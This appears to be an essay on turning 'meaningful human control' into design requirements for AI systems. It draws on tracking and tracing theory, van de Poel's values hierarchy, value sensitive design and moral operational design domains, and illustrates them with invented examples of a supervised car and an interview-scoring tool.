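# Turning meaningful human control into design requirements for AI systems

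## What meaningful human control requires and why it needs engineering requirements

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay in control of, and responsible for, what automated systems do, even when nobody steers those systems moment by moment. It began as a demand about weapons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) lists later studies that apply it to automated cars, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of the field, notes that the idea has wide support but no universally accepted definition, so anyone building a system to satisfy it must first work out what it requires.

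### From a campaign phrase to a treaty draft

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary by the British campaign group Article 36 on its government's policy. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, however, described it as "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and said that such an attack could be legal. Article 36 argued that control must be "meaningful" because a human will always set some parameters of a mission, and this alone cannot be enough. For each individual attack, it required that operators and planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason the system proposes a particular target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely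 effects. A human operator must also take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

People soon dropped the last qualification. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, records that they were already using the phrase without saying whether the control was over the weapon, its critical functions or the single attack. The institute also asked what could assure anyone that such control was taking place. It noted the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards discussed at that year's UN talks.

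States still disagree about the term "meaningful human control" and about whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree a mandate for treaty negotiations on 21 November 2026, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide its legal form afterwards. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on 18 November, keeps the term "meaningful human control". The experts' working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. The Women's International League for Peace and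 Freedom (WILPF) reports that the American delegation refused the term "human control" at one session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

The choice of label may matter less than it seems. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats "meaningful human control" and the draft's wording as interchangeable, so long as the text characterizes the control properly. For engineers, a worse edit was the deletion of a passage on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Those four are about as close as the talks have come to testable properties. Article 36 (2025), in a briefing on an earlier draft, had counted them among the core elements of meaningful control that the text contained. By January 2026, Human Rights Watch was asking the drafters to restore the passage.

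### The responsibility gap

Among the worries about autonomous weapons are that they will kill the wrong people and that nobody will answer for it. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes meaningful human control as the kind of control that is supposed to prevent such gaps.

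A gap can open without any malice when the people who know a system's limits are not the ones who feel responsible for its use. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which turned the campaign phrase into a theory, gives a hypothetical example. The programmers know very well what their weapon cannot do, but they do not feel responsible for its use because they assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

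Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that criminal responsibility usually presupposes knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a legislature declared the commander responsible for everything, blaming a commander who lacked these would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Placing a person somewhere in the process does not help much either. They borrow the example of an operator whose whole job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. This operator is present, and even causes the outcome, but has neither the information nor the options to influence it in any way that matters.

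### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain what is missing in such cases with an idea from the philosophy of free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of "guidance control". On that account, a person is responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to, because the process does not respond to those reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process beyond one person's head. If a commander acts through a weapon, or a passenger through a car, the machine is part of the process, and both conditions apply to the person and machine together.

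The first test becomes the tracking condition. A decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between the person and the final effect. The mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room, rising as the room warms and falling as it cools. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that the mercury does not respond to humidity. Likewise, a system under meaningful human control changes its behaviour when the relevant reasons change, but not when irrelevant factors do.

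Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do if things were different, so a good record does not establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. They give the example of an image classifier that is trained to tell wolves from huskies and labels every new picture correctly. It is actually responding to snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Testers can find this fault only if they think to use pictures that separate the animal from its usual background.

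The system's behaviour has to vary with both the facts and the reasons for acting. If there are children at a target, the system has to register them, and if their presence changes what the commander has reason to do, the system's conduct has to change as well.

The second test becomes the tracing condition. A system's actions must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things: first, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and second, that others may legitimately blame or praise them for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The programmers and commanders described above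 have both kinds of understanding between them, but they fail the condition because no single person has both.

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but meeting them does not prevent wrongdoing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control over it. The commander is clearly responsible for the crime, so there is no responsibility gap.

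### Why the conditions do not yet work as specifications

An engineer given these two conditions as a specification would need to ask, among other things, whose reasons the system should track. The 2018 definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they might belong to the operator, the designer, the legislator or someone else involved. For automated cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the vehicle should obey all the traffic rules set by public authority and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's own reading of them. That seems sensible, but it is a moral and political choice that doesn't follow from the condition itself. They acknowledge that two people can agree that tracking is necessary and still disagree about whether a given system achieves it. Veluwenkamp also finds an ambiguity in the account and sets out to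 resolve it before taking the design work further.

The circumstances are just as open. A care robot should arguably respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot, so one level of responsiveness would not suit both. Whether a system is under meaningful human control can also depend on things outside the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful human control on a road with separate cycle lanes but not on an ordinary street, even with the same software. A requirement that covers only the vehicle would miss this.

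It is also unclear how much understanding the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of six things a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in the particular battlespace, how quickly staff could switch it off, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders can manage all this merely because a procedure tells them to. Yet the condition also allows for someone who is only "in the position to understand", and it is hard to say how much that excludes, since a driver who has never read the manual in the glove compartment is arguably in such a position.

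Finally, the tracking condition includes the words "demonstrably and verifiably" but no procedure for demonstrating or verifying that it is met. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise the same difficulty about tracing. The system itself might need to recognize whether its user has the proper understanding, or organizations might need protocols that define when a person can and must have it. The same tracing condition could therefore lead to very different designs, such as a camera that monitors the driver under the first reading, or a training course and a licence under the second.

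UNIDIR suggested in 2014 that meaningful human control might not need a precise definition, since humanitarian law already uses undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". That may well be right for a treaty, because courts and governments can argue over a case after it has happened. But designers have to settle most questions about what the concept requires beforehand, even if they don't realize they are doing so.

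### Four properties and their standing

The most direct attempt to close the distance came from thirteen researchers at Delft University of Technology, van den Hoven among them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a system of people and AI under meaningful human control has four properties:

1. It has an explicit moral operational design domain, a statement of where it ought and ought not to operate as well as where it can, and the AI keeps within it.
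2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the situation and one another.
3. The people who must answer for the system have the ability and the authority to control it.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The group arrived at the four properties by structured brainstorming. Its members came from engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design. They followed the design theorist Kees Dorst's scheme for abductive thinking, in which a designer knows the value to achieve and the principle that should produce it, and looks for the thing to make. Here the value was meaningful human control and the principle was tracking and tracing. The researchers generated ideas, grouped them by theme and condensed the themes into the four properties. They ran no experiment and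 did not compare systems that have the properties with systems that lack them. The case for the properties therefore rests on argument, and a different team might well have grouped the ideas differently.

The researchers consider each of the four properties necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. Each property is also a matter of degree, and improving any of them should improve tracking or tracing. But the four together are not sufficient. The researchers leave the question of how much of each is enough to close study of the particular case, and they say explicitly that the properties do not translate directly into design guidelines.

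The claim that these properties are necessary for meaningful human control is less straightforward than it looks. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that their fourth property may demand more than the 2018 tracing condition did, and they defend the extra demand on the ground that it lets others inspect the links. But a system could presumably satisfy the original condition without the fourth property, provided that the right person understood the system. The property lets an outsider check whether that person does. That is a good reason to want it, but it does not show that the property is part of control itself. Having each property to some degree also does not guarantee that a system is under control, and whether passing a checklist shows much is disputed.

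### A supervised car and a scored interview

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate these properties with two imaginary systems. One is a car that drives itself under supervision. It keeps its lane, adjusts its speed, and detects and responds to objects and events, including pedestrians and other vehicles. Under normal circumstances it can complete a whole trip without help, which the manufacturer emphasizes in its advertising. The driver must still supervise constantly and be able to take over when alerted, but need not keep their hands on the wheel. The car alerts the driver with a message and a loud alarm, but does not monitor the driver's state.

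The other system scores video interviews for jobs. Candidates record answers to questions the employer wrote in advance. Software relates their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on interviews with the firm's current employees and on their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who go on to the next round. Candidates never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of them. The employer considers the tool cheap and less prone to discrimination than human screeners, and hopes it will make the workforce more diverse.

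The scenarios differ in how much time they leave for a human decision, whether there is a physical machine, and who bears the consequences. They also make the two conditions hard to meet in different ways. The car seems to repeat the problem with the programmers and commanders, since its engineers know its limits, while the person who is supposed to answer for it has learned about it partly from advertisements. With the hiring tool, the more obvious danger is that the software relies on the wrong features, as with the snow behind the wolves. The employer wants to find competent people, but the software may be tracking whatever past reviewers happened to reward, and the employer could not tell this from a list of plausible candidates.

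For either system, a design team first has to derive requirements from the value of control, because without them it has no standard to design against. It then bounds the situations in which the system may operate and allocates control and responsibility among the people involved. After that, it can build the system and record what the system does and who decided what. Anyone who wants to measure how much control there is needs these records and observations of the people who use the system. They can then judge whether the result is good enough.

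## Deriving requirements from values

A team building for meaningful human control needs a way to turn values into something it can measure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend the values hierarchy, which Ibo van de Poel introduced in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013). The hierarchy is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

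Van de Poel's main example is the housing of laying hens, where the value is animal welfare. The engineers who built battery cages knew little about animal welfare, so ethologists, who study how animals behave in their natural environment, did much of the work of translating it into norms. They arrived at four main norms: hens should have enough living space, nests to lay in, litter for scratching and dust baths, and perches to rest on. Governments then turned the norms into figures. For aviaries, where hens move between several levels, a 1999 EU directive allows at most nine hens per square metre of usable area. It also requires a nest for every seven hens, and 250 cm² of litter and 15 cm of perch for each hen.

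### Specification and "for the sake of"

Two relations connect the levels. First, each level specifies the one above it. A norm specifies what the value means in a particular setting, and a requirement specifies what would satisfy the norm. Second, each level exists for the sake of the one above. The farmer installs 15 cm of perch so that hens can rest, and hens should be able to rest for the sake of their welfare. This second relation is one-way, since animal welfare is not valued for the sake of perches. A team can also use it to work backwards from an inherited requirement to its purpose.

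Designers cannot deduce requirements from a value alone. The idea of welfare does not entail 15 cm, for example, and another team could defend a different figure. How well a good value justifies the requirements beneath it therefore depends on how plausible each step between them is.

Van de Poel proposes a check for each step. When a team moves from a value to norms, each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and together the norms should be a sufficient response. When the team moves from a norm to requirements, any design that satisfies the requirements should also satisfy the norm. Suppose the norm for a chemical plant is to maximize operational safety, and the requirement is to minimize the probability of fatal accidents by adding redundant safety valves. This requirement is adequate if injuries in that type of plant rise and fall with deaths. If they don't, the team needs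 another requirement for nonfatal accidents that injure people.

Before specifying a value, a team has to settle what the value means, a step van de Poel calls conceptualization. Tracking and tracing already define much of what meaningful human control means. The team can start from them, but they leave open whose reasons count and how much understanding is enough.

### Value sensitive design

A team still has to choose which values to put at the top of the hierarchy, and can use value sensitive design to do so. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed this method in human–computer interaction, and its web page, *About VSD*, dates it to the 1990s. Designers who follow it distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who don't interact with it but are affected by it. They also distinguish their own values from those of the stakeholders. For the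 interview-scoring tool, candidates and recruiters are direct stakeholders, and the future colleagues of whoever gets the job are indirect ones.

*Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (Umbrello, 2020) divides the work into three parts, which designers repeat in a cycle. In the conceptual part, they read the relevant literature to find the values and stakeholders likely to matter. In the empirical part, they ask the stakeholders about these values through interviews, questionnaires and surveys. In the technical part, they examine which of these values the technology can support and which it hinders.

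Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their theory of control as in line with value sensitive design. But eliciting values well does not put anyone in control. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) treats value sensitive design as an enabling set of principles because it does not directly concern a system of control. That seems right, since a team could consult everybody and build a system they all like but nobody understands.

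Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026), in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, point out that the method also lacks a concrete procedure for translating values into requirements, which van de Poel's hierarchy provides. Few researchers seem to have worked on this step. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a systematic review that found only two studies on it, although the engineering body IEEE now has a standard with a method for deriving "ethical value requirements".

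Another objection is that interviews and surveys cannot separate stakeholders' moral values from their "mere preferences, wishes and whims", an argument that *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) attributes to Manders-Huits. This matters for tracking, which concerns moral reasons in particular. A recruiter may state a preference for candidates who resemble the existing staff, but the software ought not to track that reason. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, agrees that designers cannot simply accept the values people state. He suggests that the parties deliberate together about which values there is good reason to pursue, rather than leaving the decision to designers or their clients alone.

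Combining the two methods gives roughly this procedure:

1. Identify the direct and indirect stakeholders.
2. Ask for their reasons, and examine which of these the system should respond to.
3. Write norms that respond to those reasons.
4. Write requirements for each norm, each with a threshold and a test.
5. Record who chose each norm, requirement and threshold, and why.

The last step adds the name of the person who chose each requirement to van de Poel's diagrams, which show what a requirement is for but not who chose it. The name matters for tracing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to document their deliberations so that others can inspect them and connect the system's actions to design choices. The hierarchy therefore serves as evidence as well as a planning tool.

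### A doorbell and a home assistant

Umbrello applies value sensitive design to tracking and tracing in smart homes. The study begins with a Ring doorbell camera that a man in Alabama bought in 2019. A stranger gained access to the camera and spoke through it about the man's children, who were playing basketball outside. The man sued Ring, complaining that it had not implemented two-factor authentication (a second step at login) or required customers to choose strong passwords. Ring said it had no evidence of a breach of its own systems.

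On tracing, the owner apparently did not understand that a stranger could reach the camera this way, and the company may not have told him enough to find out. Tracking failed less obviously. The camera watched the house around the clock, as he wanted, but it also exposed the family he had bought it to protect. Umbrello suggests that the device should prompt its owner during installation to turn on two-factor authentication, with a short explanation of the risks of an ordinary login. He also criticizes the lack of any warning about unusual activity.

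Umbrello illustrates the values hierarchy with a fictional case in which Mary buys a home assistant that manages her heating, lights and groceries. The hierarchy starts from efficiency, her motive for buying the assistant, and moves through norms such as "maximize autonomy" to technical requirements. He notes that a legal rule requiring devices to work together could replace that norm and would lead to different requirements.

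This example shows how the tool works, but the value at the top of the diagram is efficiency, not control. A more efficient assistant may well serve more of Mary's reasons, but that does not mean anybody understands what it does. Umbrello says that he has argued only for the approach's conceptual feasibility and that it still needs real case studies, so there is no evidence here that a team following it would have more control.

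### Two requirements for the interview tool

A derivation that starts from control might look like this example for the interview-scoring tool. The example is invented, including its numbers and the people who chose them.

In the original scenario, the software chooses which candidates go on to the next round, and nobody has to look at the others. A rejected candidate has reason to want someone who can answer for the decision, and a recruiter who may have to defend it has reason to want to understand it first. These reasons lead to a norm under tracing. The candidates and the employer also share an interest in scores that depend on competence, which leads to a second norm under tracking.

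| | From tracing | From tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | No one is rejected without a person who understands and can reverse the decision | Recommendations depend on what the answers show about fitness for the job |
| Requirement | At least six minutes of review per proposed rejection, with authority to overturn | When a candidate gives the same answers with different lighting, background or camera, the recommendation changes in at most 1 case in 100 |
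| Test | Check review times in the log; have reviewers overturn some rejections and see whether this takes effect without a manager's consent | Have actors record matched pairs of interviews and compare the recommendations |
| Who chose it | Norm: head of recruitment, after interviewing past candidates. Six minutes: project manager, as a guess | Norm: head of recruitment. 1 in 100: lead developer, as a guess |

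The tracking test checks whether a recruitment system responds to something in the picture that should make no difference, just as an image classifier might identify wolves by the snow behind them.

Neither requirement passes van de Poel's check by itself. A reviewer could meet the tracing requirement by looking at an unexplained score for six minutes, with full authority to overturn it, and still not understand it. Calvert similarly notes, in a summary of research on contestable AI (systems whose decisions people can challenge), that the person who handles a challenge needs both the capability and the authority to change the decision. The tracing norm therefore needs at least one more requirement, on what reviewers know and what the tool shows them. Software that recommends every candidate would satisfy the tracking requirement, because its recommendation would never change. A second test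 would have to make the answers worse and check that the recommendation changes.

### Several defensible requirements

The employer could have read the tracing norm differently and offered a review to any rejected candidate who asks, rather than having someone review every proposed rejection in advance. A person can reverse the decision either way, but review on request costs less and puts the burden on the candidate. A team discovers this kind of problem when everyone approves the norm and then argues about the requirement. The problem is probably worse when nobody argues because the team considered only one version.

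The disagreement can also start higher up, with the value itself, because one value can have several reasonable meanings that lead to different designs. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control over one's information, the app needs a record of what each user has agreed to share and an interface for changing it. If it means that information should flow according to the norms of its setting, so that a doctor may see what an employer may not, the designers have to establish those norms beforehand and build them into the app.

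Van de Poel's checks rule out bad specifications but usually leave more than one. The hierarchy can show where people disagree, but he concedes that it does not settle their disagreements. In his later chapter, he borrows John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same requirements without sharing all the values behind them. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, would let stakeholders define what a value means in context, because in value sensitive design the designers usually end up mediating the interpretation.

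In *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven of the Dutch research organization TNO go further and propose a team of stakeholders with a mandate to make decisions about one system in one context. The team would include legal experts, ethicists, military users, engineers, NGOs and others. A formal body, probably the government, would choose the members. The researchers acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should. The hiring tool would have the same problem, because the employer would presumably choose who speaks for the candidates.

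### Conflicting values

The employer bought the interview tool partly to save on screening staff, and reviewing every proposed rejection reduces that saving. Such a conflict becomes visible when no available design meets two requirements at once. Van de Poel describes four ways to deal with it. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost–benefit analysis. They can set a minimum for each value and accept a design that meets them all. They can respecify the values by looking for other adequate requirements that do not conflict. Or they can invent something that removes the conflict.

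His example of the last, from a lecture reported in Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, is the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in the Netherlands. The original plan was to dam it to protect the land from flooding. Environmental groups and people who used the water for fishing or sport objected that this would destroy the inlet's saltwater ecosystem. Engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protected the land while keeping the water salty.

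Not every conflict has a solution like that, and respecification is cheaper and easier to abuse. The EU's 1988 rules for battery cages covered only living space, because requiring nests, litter and perches would in effect have banned the ordinary cage, and regulators considered a ban economically undesirable. An employer could likewise cut the six minutes to one and call it a respecification. Lower cost does not show that the new requirement is still a sufficient response to the value.

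When the conflict is between people, value sensitive design offers "value dams and flows", a method that includes the features most stakeholders want and leaves out those that some strongly oppose. Herrmann and colleagues object that this aggregates responses without accounting for differences in power. That is a serious problem in recruitment, where applicants need jobs from employers. Van de Poel likewise worries that negotiated compromises may suit the powerful and still be morally unacceptable.

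The parties in conflict may include the state. In Umbrello's example, Mary tells her assistant late at night to play music at full volume, and it limits the volume to 40% because of a noise law. He counts this as tracking, since the assistant responds to the legislator's reasons as well as hers. He expects the state's reasons to prevail over the user's in many cases, but notes that no particular ranking follows from the theory itself. Whoever writes the requirements therefore has to choose a ranking, and should record it in the hierarchy as a choice.

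### Meeting the requirement and missing the value

The 1988 rules allowed battery cages with 450 cm² of floor per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and no nest, litter or perch. Herrmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in software, where a product meets its quality target but excludes people the target was meant to help. Designers simplify an interface to make it more accessible, and usability improves, but the simpler interface omits information that some users with particular needs depended on.

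A reviewer using the interview tool could open a file, answer emails for six minutes and confirm the rejection, and the log would show nothing wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn about managers who have the final say over hiring but merely sign off on the software's recommendations. There might be signs of this that the requirement does not cover, such as reviewers almost never overturning a rejection or being unable to explain one when a candidate asks. The first sign is ambiguous, because reviewers would also overturn few rejections if the software were usually right.

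Designers have some remedies for cases like these, which add to the general criticism that checklists replace judgement. Van de Poel recommends testing whether prototypes realize the intended value when used properly and how well they hold up when used in unexpected ways. He also recommends monitoring products after release, because some failures appear only then. For example, an energy-saving product may be so cheap to run that people use it more and cancel out the saving. Herrmann and colleagues would measure how the system behaves and also ask the people it affects whether it serves their values. For the hiring tool, that would mean asking rejected candidates, whom the employer has little commercial reason to contact.

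### Thresholds without evidence

Going up the hierarchy explains why there should be a review, but not why it should last six minutes rather than two or twenty. If someone asks where a threshold came from and the answer is a budget, a habit or a preference for round figures, the threshold is unsupported. The six minutes here is a guess, as noted in the table.

Official thresholds can also be hard to defend. In 1999 the EU set a minimum of 750 cm² per hen for cages with nests and perches, of which 600 cm² had to be usable, while its limit for aviaries works out at about 1,100 cm² per hen. Hens' need for space presumably changed little between 1988 and 1999. Van de Poel notes that specifications sometimes depend on current technology or on trade-offs with other values, and that good ones can take a long time to develop. He cites the historian Walter Vincenti's account of aircraft design, in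 which it took about 25 years to turn a vague notion of good "flying qualities" into reasonably well-defined requirements.

Elands and colleagues propose testing a system before its first use, for instance in simulation, to see whether it keeps unintentional harm below an acceptable level across many situations, and repeating the assessment periodically. This would provide some evidence for a threshold, but the acceptable level of harm is itself a threshold that the stakeholders still have to choose.

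Herrmann and colleagues suggest checking how sensitive outcomes are to design choices, and the six-minute review time would be fairly easy to test. The employer could give reviewers a set of files that includes known mistakes, allow two, six or fifteen minutes for each file, and see when extra time stops helping them find the mistakes. This would not show whether the employer has enough reviewers to spend that long on every file. Until someone runs such a trial, the record should list six minutes as a guess, along with who made it and when they will review it.

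## Defining where the system may morally operate

Whether a requirement is adequate depends partly on where people use the system. A six-minute review may be enough for one kind of job and far too short for another. The first of the four properties, the moral operational design domain (moral ODD), covers this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adapted the idea from driving automation, where engineers already state the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself.

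### What the domain lists for a car

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft international standard on ODDs, divides these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery means things that stay in one place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that move, including other road users and the vehicle itself.

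Developers set limits on these conditions, and one limit can depend on another. In the draft's example, a vehicle has a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Under the draft, a developer who lists rainfall without qualification has included every kind of rain, so if the vehicle can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the ODD has to give that figure.

A vehicle will usually encounter conditions outside its ODD on the roads where it is deployed, since nobody can list everything that happens on a road. It therefore has to keep comparing its surroundings with the ODD and predict when it will leave the ODD early enough to respond. It can ask a person to take over, continue in a restricted mode, or manoeuvre into a "minimal risk condition", such as being stationary at the roadside. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers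 have to show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers can't show that it is safe enough, they may have to narrow the conditions.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Under an earlier draft, described in the law firm Sidley's note *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers would have to describe the ODD's geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. A manufacturer could describe all of these without considering whether the vehicle ought to operate under those conditions.

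### From "can" to "ought"

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues criticize work on operational design domains for concentrating on technical operation and on extending the domains' boundaries. They want designers to consider values and social norms as well. Their example is a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use for nails. People know this without documentation, and if someone misuses a hammer, that person is clearly responsible, not the manufacturer. With a complex system, it is often much less clear which uses are proper and who is responsible for improper ones, so the designers should document both.

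Keeping the system within the moral ODD supports tracking, because the system then operates only where people have reason to want it to. Documenting and communicating the domain supports tracing, because designers and users can learn from it what they may have to answer for.

Even in ordinary traffic, an automated car can be within its operational design domain (ODD) but outside its moral ODD. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated car that overtakes cyclists legally but close enough to intimidate them. Cyclists and wet roads may both be within the car's ODD, but a moral ODD might still exclude the manoeuvre, or allow it only with a wider gap when there is water to splash.

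### Specifying a moral ODD

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that designers begin with an ontology, a formal description of the things in the system's environment, their properties and their relations. Engineers already do this for ordinary ODDs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that a simple tree of categories cannot capture a complex domain, and that ontologies have become the established alternative. For the interview-scoring tool, the ontology would include applicants, recruiters, vacancies, recordings and scores. It would also record how they relate, for example that the score determines who is dropped and that the applicant never sees it.

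Designers then add the morally relevant reasons, which they can collect from literature, past cases and stakeholders. Designers need to note who holds each reason. An employer may want to reduce discrimination and attract more applicants, while applicants want control over how they present themselves. The same action can also affect two people differently. When De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues wrote rules for a care robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), an expert pointed out that a rule about sharing medical data concerns both the patient and the person asking for the data. The researchers then marked whose interests each principle served.

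Rakow and colleagues propose to look for conflicts between these reasons by starting with cautious guesses about what people value and modelling how they interact with the system. Designers can then run simulations, or systematically search the situations the system could get into, to find cases where goals clash. They show these cases to stakeholders, correct the model and repeat. In the cycling example, people who see the same overtaking manoeuvre in different light or on different road surfaces might mention splashing or noise, which they would perhaps not think of in an interview. The researchers report no trial of this procedure.

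The last step is to state the exclusions. The table below is an invented example of a short moral ODD for the interview tool. Like the ISO draft, it separates what the domain includes, what it includes conditionally, and what it excludes.

| Status | Use | Main reason, and who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Recommend applicants for an interview with a recruiter, in jobs for which the employer has written down what competence means | Cheaper screening (employer); judgement on fitness for the job (applicants) |
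| Conditional | Propose rejections, if a reviewer who can overturn them examines each one | A decision someone can answer for (applicants, recruiters) |
| Conditional | Score people with a condition that affects their speech or facial expression, if they chose this over an interview with a person | Control over how they present themselves (applicants) |
| Forbidden | Infer health, pregnancy or ethnic origin from face or voice | Privacy and equal treatment (applicants) |
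| Forbidden | Score current staff to decide on promotion or dismissal | They recorded their interviews for another purpose (staff) |

This table contains at least two conflicts. To check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the employer has to know which applicants belong to it, and some would rather not say. Applicants who want to avoid the software because of a disability may have to disclose the disability first. The employer could solve the second problem by offering everyone an interview with a person, at some cost.

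On technical grounds alone, the tool might well be best suited to the use in the last row, since its training data came from current employees. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving an ODD from data, which gives engineers a bounded description they can monitor. Such a method can identify the conditions that a system's data covers, but it cannot show that the employees would object.

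A team that builds the tool on a general-purpose model has an added difficulty because the model has no particular domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that such models have too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate their risks as a whole, and calls for a separate assessment of each intended use. The rule about rainfall applies here too. An employer that permits "recruitment" without qualification permits every kind of recruitment, including for jobs the team never considered.

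### Keeping the system inside

Once the boundary is written down, the system still needs a way to stay within it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list several techniques that could help. Most come from aviation and driving, and they suit different parts of a moral ODD.

A geofence is a virtual boundary on a map that a drone or vehicle will not cross. It works as long as the morally relevant facts are tied to a location and the map is up to date. A geofence around a hospital, for example, does not protect patients who have been moved to a school. Software that does not move through physical space needs a different kind of limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the work of financial AI agents into 52 use cases and proposes that an agent should recognize a request outside its assessed domain, then halt, refuse or escalate. For instance, an agent assessed for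 market research should refuse to take actions related to margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money. The interview tool could likewise accept only applications for listed vacancies and reject the files of current staff.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest envelope protection as a way to limit how people and the system interact. In an aircraft, this prevents the pilot from giving commands that would take the plane outside its operating limits. The interview tool could similarly block a rejection until a reviewer has recorded a decision, but like the six-minute minimum, this cannot make the reviewer think about the decision.

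Envelope protection also restricts people, which is awkward in a method meant to keep them in control. The same researchers want humans, not the AI, to decide whether the system should ever leave its moral ODD. Designers therefore have to choose who can override which limits. For the interview tool, it would be reasonable to let nobody override the bans on the two forbidden uses during operation, but to let a named manager change the conditional ones and record why.

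Neither technique addresses what happens to applicants as a group. Developers could try to give a probabilistic guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the pass rates of men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral constraints the hardest to enforce, and warn that such guarantees might not hold in real-world use. One reason is that a guarantee calculated from past applicants may fail when different people apply. Nor would it help an individual whom the software misjudges, and control over self-presentation has no obvious rate to calculate. Someone must also choose the five-point limit, which again raises the problem of unsupported thresholds.

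Drift detection helps with the first of these weaknesses by looking for changes in the relation between the data a system receives and what it is supposed to predict. Suppose the employer moves most of its staff to remote work, and people who speak confidently on video no longer get better reviews than the rest. A drift detector could detect this, though perhaps only after a year, when the new reviews come in. It could not detect that applicants had come to find face scoring unacceptable, because the data might look the same, so the team would have to go back and ask them.

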